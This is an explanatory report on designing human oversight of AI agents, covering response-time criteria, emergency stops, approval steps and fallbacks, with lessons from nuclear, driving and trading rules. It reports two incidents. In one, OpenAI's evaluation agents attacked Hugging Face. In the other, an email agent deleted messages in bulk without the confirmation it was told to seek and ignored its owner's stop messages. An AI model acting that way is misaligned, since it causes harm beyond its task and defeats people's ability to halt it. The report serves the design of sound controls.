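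*Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions* reports that the 1984 edition gave designers simple timing rules, with conservative margins, for deciding whether an operator could start a safety system or whether it had to start automatically. The next edition, ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994), had separate time intervals for diagnosing a problem and for acting on it. Its purpose, as reproduced in GlobalSpec's standards catalogue, was to give operators intervals within the range of "empirically valid response times" and to avoid overburdening them.

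The most useful feature of this approach is that it lets designers conclude that no person should be responsible for intervening. If the interval is too short for a person to respond, the system has to act by itself. AI laws, by contrast, mostly assume that a human should oversee the system and leave the provider to find out whether a human can.

The current edition, ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019, reaffirmed October 2024), covers how to identify, calculate, validate, track and document the time requirements for manual actions. Tracking matters because a response time that was accurate when a plant opened may be wrong after the plant changes its equipment or cuts its staff.

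The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used the standard to judge operators' response times. But according to a later letter on the NRC's website, its advisory committee on reactor safety advised in 1995 against relying on the 1994 edition to settle a safety issue, because the technical basis for the standard wasn't available for review. The same objection would apply to an AI provider that published a response time without the tests it was based on.

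The fullest account of the method is the NRC's 2007 guide *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852), which concerns fires. Older nuclear plants normally have to protect their backup shutdown equipment with fire barriers or distance, but some asked for permission to send an operator to work the equipment by hand instead, for example by reopening a valve. The guide helps NRC staff decide whether that operator would get there in time.

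The analysis uses a timeline with four points:

- *T*₀: someone or something detects the fire
- *T*₁: the crew has confirmed the fire, located it and decided what to do
- *T*₂: the operator has finished the action and checked that it worked
- *T*₃: the latest moment by which the action must be complete

The plant has to show that *T*₂ plus a margin is no later than *T*₃. If one action can't start until another has finished, their times are added together. The period up to *T*₂ includes finding the procedure, collecting tools and walking to the valve, which a planner might easily leave out. An AI company could make the same mistake by timing how long it takes to press a stop button but not how long it takes to find the right login.

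The guide distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. An action is feasible if a crew has shown that it can be done, even if they succeeded only once in three attempts. It is reliable only if different crews can repeat it under varying conditions with a high success rate. Many claims about human oversight of AI are at best claims of feasibility.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects a plant to demonstrate a manual action before relying on it, with at least one randomly selected crew at minimum staffing. Random selection prevents the plant from choosing its fastest people. More complex actions need repeat demonstrations. If the crew takes too long, the plant can add staff, store tools closer to where the crew needs them, or replace the manual action with fire protection.

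The margin covers what a demonstration can't reproduce, such as smoke, a locked door, a stiff handwheel or an operator at the far end of the plant. Experts consulted by the NRC in 2004 suggested doubling the demonstrated time, but the NRC did not require this. For the purchasing agent, doubling a demonstrated time of 14 minutes would mean having 28 minutes available, so the company would have to be able to absorb a loss of 42,000 euros.

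Staffing rules address the delay that occurs when nobody is free to respond. The operators a plant relies on for these actions can't also serve in its fire brigade, because during a fire they would have to do both jobs at once. A company that makes its night IT desk responsible for stopping an AI agent should likewise consider what else the desk would be doing during a serious fault.

The amount of analysis the NRC expects depends on how much time operators have and how complicated the action is. If they have several hours for a simple action, a brief justification is enough. If they have tens of minutes at most and the action is complicated, the NRC expects much more and warns that the method may not be able to show that the action is reliable. AI regulators could do the same, requiring little paperwork about response times for a tool whose mistakes take weeks to do harm.

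### When the figures don't fit

Nuclear plants have sometimes adjusted the figures when the result was unfavorable. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) warned about an increase in changes that relied on operators instead of automatic systems, often without enough thought about human performance.

At Salem Unit 2 in New Jersey, operators had to switch the emergency cooling system to another water source after certain accidents. The plant's revised procedure was based on them having 11.3 minutes to do this. The NRC found too little evidence that they could finish in time in the hardest case, when a valve failed to close automatically. The plant's simulator couldn't reproduce that failure, and the crew tests had left out the extra steps it required. The plant also hadn't allowed for credible mistakes by the operators.

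The other case, at Prairie Island in Minnesota, involved the time available. An emergency water intake turned out to be too small when the river was low. The plant's owner planned for operators to shut off less important uses of water after an earthquake. It assumed they would have at least an hour to do this because a canal would keep supplying water, although the canal was not designed to withstand earthquakes. The regulator took enforcement action.

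Changing an assumption is sometimes justified, and the NRC accepts that an estimate of the time available may be too cautious. But whoever makes the change should have to show why the new figure is more accurate. An AI company that raises its acceptable loss until its response time fits within the time available should likewise have to justify the change.

Nuclear plant operators can calculate how quickly a reactor heats up, and they regularly train their crews on known accidents. Most AI deployers lack these advantages, and nobody can do an equivalent calculation for every way an AI agent could go wrong. A deployer can still do the analysis for the failures it can foresee, and treat the result as the longest time it can safely assume for the rest.

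### What studies of drivers show

The largest body of evidence on how quickly people take over from automation comes from driving. In a 2019 meta-analysis, Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies, mostly in simulators, in which drivers had to take back control from an automated car. The average take-over time was about 2.7 seconds, but the averages for different groups and conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds.

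Drivers took longer to take over if they were holding a device such as a phone or doing another task that required them to look away from the road. They were faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already taken over in the same experiment, and when the car alerted them with sound or vibration. Drivers also differed more from each other in conditions where the average time was longer, so a rule based on the average would fail most often in those conditions.

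A later meta-analysis by Weaver and DeLucia (2022) covered 51 experiments and also looked at how well people drove after taking over. Drivers did worse if they had been doing something else beforehand, especially something that competed for the same abilities as driving. There was weak evidence that they also did worse when given less time. Extra information during the take-over made no clear difference, so designers have little reason to expect that adding more to the screen will shorten the time to judge.

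Because people take over faster when the situation is urgent, a short take-over time may show only that the researchers gave them little time. When Eriksson and Stanton let drivers take over without any urgency in a 2017 study, individual times ranged from about two to 26 seconds.

Researchers usually measure response time up to the moment the driver first steers or brakes, when the driver may not yet be in full control. In a simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers took around 40 seconds to regain stable control of the car. Some drivers don't respond at all, and an average of successful take-overs leaves them out. The Straits Times column mentions an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object.

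The 2.7 seconds does not apply to other kinds of oversight, because a driver sits at the controls of a single vehicle and usually knows what it is supposed to be doing. The duty officer has to unlock her phone, work out which agent is involved and decide whether 20 similar orders are a fault or a large delivery. The driving studies are more useful for showing what slows people down, since an overseer who is busy with something else will probably also need extra time.

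### Time limits in actual rules

Several sectors have rules that set time limits in seconds or minutes. The rules in this table cover different parts of the response, and their limits start at different moments.

| Rule | What has to happen | Time limit | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules on algorithmic trading | The monitoring system raises an alert | 5 seconds | The event that causes the alert |
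| UN regulation on automated lane keeping | The driver gets time to take over before the car starts to stop by itself | At least 10 seconds | The car's request to take over |
| California, emergency telephone line for driverless cars | Remote staff pick up the call | 30 seconds | The call |
| California, voice device on driverless cars | An emergency official reaches remote staff | 30 seconds | The official's request |
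| California, emergency exclusion zones | The manufacturer directs its fleet to leave or avoid the area | 2 minutes | Receipt of the official's message |
| US nuclear emergency rules | The plant declares an emergency | 15 minutes | Operators have indications that conditions have crossed a set threshold |
| US rules for newer large gas pipelines | The operator closes the valves around a rupture | 30 minutes | The operator identifies the rupture |
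| EU regulation on terrorist content online | The hosting company removes the content or blocks access to it | 1 hour | Receipt of a removal order |

None of these limits covers the whole time from the first sign of a problem to an effective intervention. The trading rule covers the time to notice a problem and issue an alert, while California's 30 seconds mainly covers the wait for an available person. The pipeline limit starts only after the controller has recognised a rupture, which is the hardest part, so a controller who takes an hour to recognise one still has 30 minutes to close the valves. Other provisions require operators to identify ruptures as soon as practicable but set no limit in minutes.

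Even specialists sometimes give a response time without saying when it starts. In January 2008 comments, available on the NRC's website, a reviewer of an industry paper on nuclear operators' response times asked, "Less than 30 minutes from what?" The paper could have meant from the start of the event or from when operators received an indication of it. The reviewer also asked whether one of the figures was the minimum time operators must have or the maximum they could take. A deployer that reads "five minutes" in a provider's instructions should ask the same questions.

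### California's 30 seconds

California sets some of the clearest response-time limits for any AI system on public roads. Firefighters or police officers who find a driverless car in their way need to reach someone who can move it. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules in April 2026. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation.

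California DMV's adopted text, *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, requires the manufacturer to certify that it has a dedicated emergency line whenever a car is on a public road. Staff must answer calls within 30 seconds, and the same limit applies when an official uses the voice device near the car. These provisions apply to vehicles that can drive themselves without a human fallback and have a maximum loaded weight below 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), which excludes heavy lorries.

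The person who answers must have "situational awareness" of the vehicle, so a manufacturer cannot meet the limit with call-centre staff who answer quickly but then put the firefighter on hold. The manufacturer must also have remote staff who can immobilise the vehicle, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs.

However, the text doesn't limit how long any of this may take once someone has answered. A company could answer in ten seconds, take ten minutes to move the car and still meet the 30-second limit. The California DMV's press release *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the limit as a duty to "respond" within 30 seconds, which could suggest that the car has to move by then.

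The two-minute limit has a similar gap. It applies to the manufacturer's instruction to its fleet, and the text sets no deadline for the cars to leave the area. A fixed deadline might be unreasonable for a car in heavy traffic, but the DMV could require companies to record how long their cars take to leave.

A 30-second limit is largely a staffing requirement. Under the assumptions used earlier, if a company received 10 calls an hour lasting five minutes each on average, two people would answer about 22% of calls too late, three about 5%, and four less than 1%. The DMV didn't have to specify how many people a company needs, because the company has to work that out to meet the limit. The DMV could still ask for call records, since a certificate shows only what the manufacturer has promised.

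### How long it took to notice an attack

A fast response to alerts achieves little if nobody notices the problem. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's incident report of August 2026 and Fortune's coverage give these dates:

| Date | Event | Days since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
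| 11 July | The attack begins | 0 |
| 13 July | The attack ends | 2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 5 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them | 9 |

Hugging Face presumably noticed the attack before telling the public, so it took at most five days to detect it. OpenAI may also have had suspicions before 20 July. But the attack had been over for a week by the time OpenAI traced the agents, so even an instant stop button would have been too late to prevent it.

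The victim made the attack public before OpenAI, which could stop the agents, had traced them. OpenAI took far longer to notice than it would plausibly have needed to judge or act, and a policy that measured response time from when an overseer received an alert would have left out that delay. If the policy measures from the first sign in the system's own records, investigators can work out the delay afterwards, even if nobody saw the sign at the time.

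An emergency line like California's would help outsiders who already know whose system is causing trouble. A firefighter can see which company operates a driverless car, but the victim of a cyberattack may not know whose agents are responsible, so developers also need to search their own records when another company reports an attack. OpenAI took four days from Hugging Face's disclosure to trace its agents, and a rule could set a time limit for that search.

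### Putting the figure in writing

A useful statement of a response time gives its start and end points, the assumed workload and how often the overseers meet it. For the purchasing agent, the company might write: "With six or seven alerts an hour, the duty officer blocks the agent within 35 minutes of the first duplicate order in 19 cases out of 20. By then, the agent may have spent 52,500 euros."

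This looks worse than a promise to intervene promptly, and a company may be reluctant to write it where a regulator could read it. But it would show a manager who can accept a loss of at most 6,000 euros that the duty officer can't be the only safeguard. If the clause on "Reaction timeframe" in the draft European standard leads providers to supply the figures for their part of this calculation, deployers could work out the rest before they buy the system.

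The company would also have to test the stated response time. The calculation assumes a certain number of alerts and an officer who needs five minutes for each, and both may change within months. Unannounced night drills would show whether 35 minutes is realistic, but, as with planted errors, a few successes can't confirm a claim about 19 cases in 20. Records of real alerts are better evidence once there are enough of them, provided the system logs when each problem began as well as when somebody opened the alert.

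## By what means: override, reversal, takeover and stopping

A duty officer who opens an alert in time still needs a control that fits the situation. Blocking the purchasing agent stops the duplicate orders, but someone still has to cancel those already placed and order the supplies the company needs. The officer may have to use several controls, each with its own login and limits.

### Six kinds of intervention

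| Intervention | What the overseer needs | What it leaves undone | When it comes too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disregard | Sight of the output, a reason to doubt it, and freedom to ignore it | The system makes the same error in other cases | Someone, or another program, has already acted on the output |
| Override | The same, plus a login and the authority to enter a different decision | The fault behind the decision | The decision has taken effect |
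| Reverse | A record of what the system did, and access to everything it changed | Whatever happened before the reversal | Someone outside has relied on the action or refuses to undo it |
| Take over | Knowledge of the current situation, working controls, and the skill to do the job | The fault, and any work a person is too slow to do | Less time remains than the person needs to understand the situation |
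| Pause | A control that holds the next action, and permission to cause a delay | Everything the system has already sent | The harmful action has gone out |
| Stop | A control that works even if the system doesn't cooperate, and permission to interrupt the work | Past actions, and the job the system was doing | The harmful action has gone out |

Disregarding an output takes the least effort, but it works only if a person reviews the output before it takes effect. A radiologist can ignore a wrong mark on a scan because she writes the report. If a hiring tool's scores go straight to a program that sends out rejections, a manager who ignores a score changes nothing.

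An override corrects one decision. A manager who overrides 40 scores in a week has helped 40 applicants, but the tool will probably make the same mistake with the next one unless she can report the pattern to someone who can fix it.

Reversal is usually much slower than the original action. The purchasing agent placed 1,080 duplicate orders in six hours. If each order took three minutes to cancel, an employee would need 54 hours to cancel them all, and some suppliers would have shipped the goods before she reached their orders.

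Taking over works best when a person can do the job at roughly the system's speed. A driver can steer a car, and a purchasing manager can place urgent orders by telephone. Nobody can keep up with a program that sends a thousand orders a second, so a person who takes over from it will do far less of the work or none of it.

A pause keeps the agent's place in its task so that it can resume, whereas a stop ends the task. A mistaken pause usually does less harm than a mistaken stop, but it can still do some, because events continue while the agent waits.

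### What machinery standards specify

Article 14 of the AI Act mentions a "stop" button or similar procedure. Factories have used emergency stops for decades, and the international standard for them, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), also known as ISO 13850, is far more specific about how one has to work:

- A single human action triggers it.
- It is available at all times and overrides every other function, without disabling protections such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people.
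- It brings dangerous movement to a halt without creating new hazards and without anyone having to do anything else.
- It stays in force until a person deliberately resets it, and no start command works in the meantime.
- Resetting it doesn't restart the machine.

The 2015 edition is still current, although BSI's catalogue entry, *Safety of machinery. Emergency stop function. Principles for design* (2015), lists it as under review.

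The designer must also make the emergency stop safe enough that nobody needs to consider the consequences before pressing it. This may be the most useful requirement for AI, because it moves the difficult judgement from a frightened operator to an engineer who has weeks to think about it. In the purchasing example, the duty officer spent four minutes deciding what to do. If she had known that blocking the agent could never cause serious harm, she could have blocked it first and investigated afterwards.

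ISO also treats the emergency stop as a complement to other protection, so a manufacturer can't fit one instead of a guard around a blade. By the same reasoning, an AI provider shouldn't use a stop button to justify having no spending limit. The standard doesn't apply to machines where an emergency stop wouldn't reduce the risk, and there are probably some AI systems where it wouldn't either.

Each emergency stop has a defined "span of control", meaning the section of machinery it stops. AI companies often leave the span of their stop controls vague. A button marked "stop agent" might stop one agent, every agent the company runs, or one agent but not the programs it has started.

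A related standard on the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, defines three ways of stopping. In a category 0 stop, according to Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems*, the control system immediately removes power from the motors and other moving parts. This is an uncontrolled stop, and a heavy blade may keep spinning. In a category 1 stop, according to Schneider Electric, the machine brakes with the power on, and the power goes off once the machine has stopped. In a category 2 stop, the power stays on after the machine comes to a controlled halt.

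A category 0 stop can make a raised tool fall, so the tool needs a mechanical brake. *Stop Categories*, an engineering blog article, recommends category 2 for machines that need power to stay safe, but notes that the standards don't permit it for emergency stops. A category 2 stop leaves the power on, so people nearby are still exposed to whatever the machine might do next.

### The same stops for an AI agent

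An AI agent's ability to act on other systems is its closest equivalent to electrical power. This ability depends on a running process (the program itself) and credentials (the passwords and access keys it uses to log in to them). With this analogy, the three categories apply fairly well to AI agents.

| Category | For a machine | For an AI agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut the power at once | End the process and revoke the credentials at once | May leave a transaction half finished |
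| 1 | Controlled stop, then cut the power | Finish or undo the current transaction, then end the process and revoke the credentials | The system keeps acting for a short time |
| 2 | Controlled stop, power kept | Pause the agent, which stays logged in | The agent could start acting again |

Ending an agent's process isn't enough by itself to stop it, because many servers automatically restart a stopped program, and orders already in a queue may still go out. Revoking the agent's credentials is often more reliable because other systems then reject its requests wherever it is running. But some systems accept an existing login session until it expires, which can take an hour or more.

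The agent also needs its own credentials. If it logs in with the purchasing manager's account, revoking its access locks her out just when she has to cancel 1,080 orders.

Half-finished transactions are the main argument for a controlled stop. Suppose the agent is moving a hospital's order for surgical gloves to a cheaper supplier, and has cancelled the old order but not yet placed the new one. A category 0 stop then would leave the hospital with no gloves on order. Databases avoid this problem by grouping changes so that either all take effect or none do. Two suppliers' ordering systems rarely offer anything similar, so the provider has to plan how to complete or undo each kind of transaction.

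A category 1 stop also needs care, because an agent that has gone wrong shouldn't handle its own cleanup. A separate, much simpler program could spend up to, say, ten seconds trying to close the open transaction, then revoke the agent's credentials whether or not it had succeeded. The purchasing agent, which places one order every 20 seconds, could place at most one more duplicate in that time.

A category 2 stop suits cases where an overseer wants to examine something odd before deciding what to do. For emergencies, the machinery rule seems right for agents too, and the stop should leave the agent unable to act.

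### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, an automated system at the US broker Knight Capital bought and sold shares worth billions of dollars by mistake. The main public account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

The system, called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In the days before, a Knight technician installing new code missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked his work. That server still held old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a setting in the new orders happened to activate it. Because of a change Knight had made in 2005 and never tested, the old code no longer detected when an order was complete, so it kept sending more orders. From 212 customer orders,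 SMARS produced over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second.

Before the market opened at 9:30 a.m., an internal system at Knight sent a group of staff 97 emails identifying an error, starting at about 8:01. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

Once the market opened, senior staff saw a large volume of shares building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The monitoring tool didn't display that limit or raise automated alerts, and its reports became inaccurate as trading volume rose. Staff also couldn't quickly tell where the shares were coming from.

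People at Knight knew early that something was wrong, but they had no procedure for halting SMARS when it malfunctioned or for handling a serious incident. The technology team looked for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old code on those servers too and made the problem worse.

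Disconnecting SMARS would have stopped the faulty orders whatever their cause, whereas a repair works only if the diagnosis is right. The SEC concluded that technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Such guidance matters as much as the ability to disconnect, because Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, and an engineer might well hesitate to interrupt any of it on her own judgement.

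Stopping didn't end the losses either. Knight still held about 3.5 billion dollars of shares it had bought and owed 3.15 billion dollars of shares it had sold without owning, and it eventually lost over 460 million dollars on them. The faulty trades also moved share prices, so some other investors paid more or received less than they otherwise would have.

The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty against Knight, in its first case under a rule that already required brokers to have controls against erroneous orders. Knight had assessed itself and concluded that it complied. Its staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned.

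### The EU's trading rules

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, sets rules for firms that trade by algorithm and covers most of what Knight lacked.

Article 12 requires a "kill functionality" that lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every exchange it uses. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, trading desk or client is responsible for each order, because otherwise it would have to cancel every order to be sure of including the right ones.

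The kill function cancels orders but doesn't necessarily stop the program that sends them. It would have done little at Knight, where SMARS kept sending orders and millions had already become trades. RTS 6 separately requires firms to have arrangements for shutting down an algorithm, managing the orders and positions that remain, and deciding when to use the kill function. Firms must also be able to shut down without disrupting the market, which is similar to the AI Act's requirement to halt in a safe state.

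The rules also require that compliance staff can always contact whoever has access to the kill function, or have access themselves. The trader in charge of an algorithm must monitor it in real time, and so must a risk control function that doesn't report to the trader. The firm has to test its contact procedures periodically, including those for out-of-hours emergencies, to make sure that people with enough authority can reach each other in time. If the purchasing agent's owner had followed similar rules, the night IT desk would at least have known whom to call.

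The five-second limit on alerts also comes from RTS 6. The FCA's *Article 12 General monitoring obligations*, from the UK financial regulator's handbook, sets the same limit for trading venues. At the rate Knight was trading, it would have made about 7,400 trades in five seconds.

After the alert, RTS 6 requires remedial action only "as soon as possible". Its recitals add that firms should have regard to a reasonable level of efficiency and expenditure. So even these unusually detailed rules set a numerical time limit only for the software, not for the person. They rely on automatic limits for the fastest faults.

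RTS 6 predates the widespread use of AI in trading, but supervisors still apply it. In February 2026, the EU's markets regulator published a non-binding briefing on supervising algorithmic trading, including trading that uses AI (ESMA, 2026). A law firm's summary, CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, describes the automatic limits and stress tests in much the same terms as the 2017 text, so those parts have apparently not changed.

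According to the CMS briefing, a firm that buys its algorithms from an outside provider must be able to suspend or terminate trading without the provider's consent. Any company that buys an AI agent as an online service should want the same right in its contract.

Detailed rules don't guarantee that firms follow them. The FCA reviewed a sample of trading firms and found that their compliance with RTS 6 varied significantly, even allowing for differences in size and business, according to CMS's *FCA: Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*.

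### The agent that deleted a mailbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was using an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw to manage her email. It had worked well on a test inbox for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. She had told it to confirm before acting, but on her real inbox it began deleting messages in bulk without asking.

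Yue sent messages from her phone ordering the agent to stop, but it carried on, according to Krebs on Security (2026), which relies on her screenshots. She ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. She later told the agent that she couldn't stop it until she had "killed all the processes on the host", in a message that appears in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, puts the loss at hundreds of emails. Most of what is known comes from Yue's own posts.

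Yue had most of what an overseer needs. She noticed the problem while it was happening, understood it, and had every right to stop an agent working on her own mailbox. But she lacked a remote stop that worked without the agent's cooperation. She could only send messages asking the agent to stop, and the agent was the component that had gone wrong. The control that did work, a category 0 stop, was in another room.

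The approval step had the same weakness, because "Confirm before acting" was an instruction and nothing in the mailbox prevented a deletion that Yue hadn't confirmed. A technical approval step would let the agent propose deletions but give only the user permission to carry them out. If the agent had used its own revocable login to the mailbox, Yue might also have been able to cut off its access from her phone.

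### Actions that nobody can undo

Some harm is done as soon as an agent's action takes effect. The agent may email a patient's records to the wrong person, or pay a fraudster who empties the account within minutes. Stopping the agent afterwards prevents further actions like these, but a person can prevent the original harm only by refusing to approve the action beforehand.

Approving every action takes a lot of time. If an agent takes 400 actions a day and a careful approval takes two minutes, approving them all would take more than 13 hours. If only ten of those actions are irreversible, approving just those would take 20 minutes.

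Somebody therefore has to sort actions into reversible and irreversible ones in advance, and small technical details can change how an action is classified. Deleting an email, for example, is reversible only if the email goes to a bin, where it might be kept for 30 days. An opinion article on Mondaq argues that agents working in mailboxes usually leave a way to recover, whereas payments and physical actions have far more serious consequences. This is a reasonable starting point, though a mailbox with no bin would be an exception.

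A rough calculation can help with actions where the loss is financial. Approval is worth its cost if

*p* × *c* × *L* > *k*

where *p* is the probability that the action is wrong, *c* the share of wrong actions that the approver catches, *L* the loss from a wrong action, and *k* the cost of one approval, including the delay. Suppose one action in 500 is wrong, approvers catch 60% of those, and an approval costs three euros. Approving a payment of 20,000 euros prevents an average loss of 0.002 × 0.6 × 20,000 = 24 euros, so it is clearly worthwhile. For a 500-euro order, the figure is 60 cents.

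The calculation treats each error as a separate event, but the purchasing agent's errors came 1,080 at a time. So although it seems to justify letting the agent place small orders freely, approval would still make sense once the night's total passed a spending limit. Approval fatigue will probably also lower the share of mistakes that reviewers catch, so they may catch more if they are asked for fewer approvals.

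Under the EU's trading rules, people are asked to approve very few orders, and they have a reason to be suspicious of each one. Automatic limits block orders that are unusually large or badly priced. A firm can send a blocked order only for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. Its risk management function must first verify the order, and a designated person must authorise it.

A delay can help here too, as with the hiring tool's rejection emails. If a company held payments for an hour or kept deleted files for a month, a pause or stop would come in time. This doesn't work where speed is the reason for using the system.

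The Mondaq article is more pessimistic about both approval and stopping. It argues that the most advanced agents act too fast and too opaquely for people to follow, so a human in the loop and a kill switch are impossible where they matter most. It recommends that other AI systems monitor such agents and warn people in terms they can act on. The argument is strong against approval, because an approver has to understand what she is approving, but weaker against stopping, because a good emergency stop doesn't require understanding the fault. Such a stop is hard to build for an agent that runs a company's payments, however, because interrupting every payment also does serious harm.

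### Testing the stop

RTS 6 requires firms to test their business continuity arrangements every year, including those for shutting algorithms down. Firms must also run an annual stress test, without affecting live trading, at twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months. Testing at high volumes is sensible because Knight's monitoring tool became unreliable when trading was heaviest.

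To test the stop on an AI agent, a tester could give the agent a long task, trigger the stop at an unpredictable moment, and record:

- how long it took until the agent's last action reached another system
- whether queued actions still went out
- what happened to half-finished transactions
- whether the agent restarted by itself, or as soon as somebody reset the control
- whether the control worked from the duty officer's own phone and login

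The last of these would probably have revealed Yue's problem. Her weeks with a test inbox showed that the agent could sort email, but not whether she could stop it from another room. A test copy can also have different logins from the live system, so at least some tests should be run on the live system. For an agent that orders office supplies, this means interrupting it for a few minutes at a quiet time of day.

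A stop control can fail without anyone noticing, for instance when someone changes a password or an update moves the agent to a new server. If such faults occur at random at an average rate of *λ* a year, and a test every *T* years finds and fixes them, the control is broken for this share of the time:

1 − (1 − e^(−*λT*)) / (*λT*)

With one fault every two years on average (*λ* = 0.5), the results are:

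| Time between tests | Chance that the stop doesn't work when needed |
|---|---|
| One year | 21% |
| Three months | 6% |
| One month | 2% |
| One week | 0.5% |

An annual test therefore seems too infrequent for an agent that can spend money or delete data, especially because AI products change often and each change can break something. Software can run most of the test automatically after every update. It can't check whether the duty officer remembers where the control is, so she should also use the control herself about once a month.

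## What the system does when no human responds

A stop control that passes every test still needs someone to use it. If the duty officer's phone is on silent at 2 a.m., the system's fallback determines what happens next. Every system has a fallback, even if nobody chose it, and the purchasing agent's was to keep ordering.

### Six possible fallbacks

| Fallback | What the system does | Example | Main danger |
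|---|---|---|---|
| Hold and wait | Keeps the action ready until someone approves or rejects it | A payment to a new supplier | The wait may never end |
| Refuse | Cancels the action and moves on to other work | A request to delete a customer's records | A legitimate request fails, perhaps without anyone noticing |
| Stop | Ends all its work | An agent that is sending out confidential files | Useful work stops too |
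| Continue with reduced powers | Does only what someone approved in advance | An insulin pump giving a preset background dose | The remaining powers may still be too great |
| Hand over | Passes control to another person or system | An alert that moves on to the duty manager | The second person may not answer either |
| Carry on | Continues as before | Sorting newsletters into folders | Any fault continues as well |

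For the first few minutes, holding an action has the same effect as refusing it, but held actions pile up. A manager who finds 300 held payments at 8 a.m. will probably approve many of them without checking. If the system had refused them, anyone who still needed a payment would have had to request it again, which is inconvenient but filters out payments nobody wanted.

Handing over to a second person is an incomplete fallback, because the designer still has to decide what happens if that person doesn't respond either. If the fallback is to stop, the designer also has to specify how the system stops, since an abrupt stop and a controlled one can have very different effects.

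### Comparing the harm from stopping and from continuing

The right fallback depends on how much harm the system could do by stopping and how much it could do by continuing.

| | Continuing would do little harm | Continuing could do serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Stopping would do little harm** | Sorting newsletters: carry on | A 20,000-euro payment to an unfamiliar account: hold |
| **Stopping could do serious harm** | An insulin pump at its background rate: continue with reduced powers | A car in a motorway lane whose driver is asleep: try to hand over, then stop in the safest place within reach |

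The payment is the easiest of the serious cases. A supplier paid a day late loses very little, whereas money sent to a fraudster is probably gone for good. The system should hold the payment, at least until the delay would do damage, as it might with wages on payday.

An insulin pump can't safely stop, because someone with type 1 diabetes can become dangerously ill within hours without insulin. But if it keeps calculating doses from a faulty glucose sensor, it could give an overdose. When automated pumps lose the sensor signal, they typically return to a preset background rate. Designers can therefore often make it much safer for a system to keep running by disabling a few of its functions.

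A car whose driver does not respond has no safe option. Another driver may hit it from behind if it stops in its lane, and it may hit something itself if it drives on past the limits of its automation. Clause 5.2.4 of the draft European standard appears to cover events that move too fast for any human to respond. In those cases, the fallback has to prevent the harm without human help.

For financial losses, rough arithmetic can help. Holding is worthwhile if

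*p* × *C* > *S*

where *p* is the probability that the alarm is right, *C* the further loss if the system continues until a person arrives, and *S* the cost of the hold. After 12 duplicates, the purchasing agent has another 1,068 to place before 8 a.m., worth 534,000 euros. Even if only one alarm in 100 is right, *p* × *C* is 5,340 euros, and few companies would lose that much by getting their office supplies a few hours late.

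### Automated lane keeping: UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) is one of the most complete fallback rules. It covers cars that steer, accelerate and brake by themselves within a lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic. The driver doesn't have to drive but must be ready to take over. The regulation has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to United Nations treaty records.

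It works in stages:

1. The car monitors the driver. It treats the driver as unavailable unless at least two signs, such as blinking and head movement, have each shown otherwise within the last 30 seconds. If they haven't, it gives a warning.
2. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car issues a "transition demand", which is a request to take over. It also does this if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second, or if the car detects a failure or a situation it can't handle.
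3. The demand combines a visual signal with sound or vibration, and any film on the car's own screens stops. Within four seconds the demand must become more insistent and, if the car is moving, include a physical signal such as vibration.
4. The car keeps driving while it waits. It may slow down, but normally it may not stop unless the traffic requires it.
5. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre", no earlier than ten seconds after the demand began. After a severe failure it may start at once.
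6. The car turns on its hazard lights and slows down, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². It stops wherever the risk is lowest in the circumstances, and changes lanes to get there if it is able to.
7. The automation then switches off. The car can't move again without manual input, and the driver has to restart the engine before using the automation again.

Suppose a driver falls asleep at 130 km/h just after the car has confirmed that he is available. The car may take 30 seconds to detect this and another 15 to issue the demand. If it begins the manoeuvre ten seconds later and brakes at 4 m/s², it stops about 64 seconds after he fell asleep, having travelled a little over two kilometres.

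This is tolerable because the automation is still working and only the driver has failed. The purchasing agent, by contrast, has itself gone wrong, so it can't safely carry on while it waits for someone to answer.

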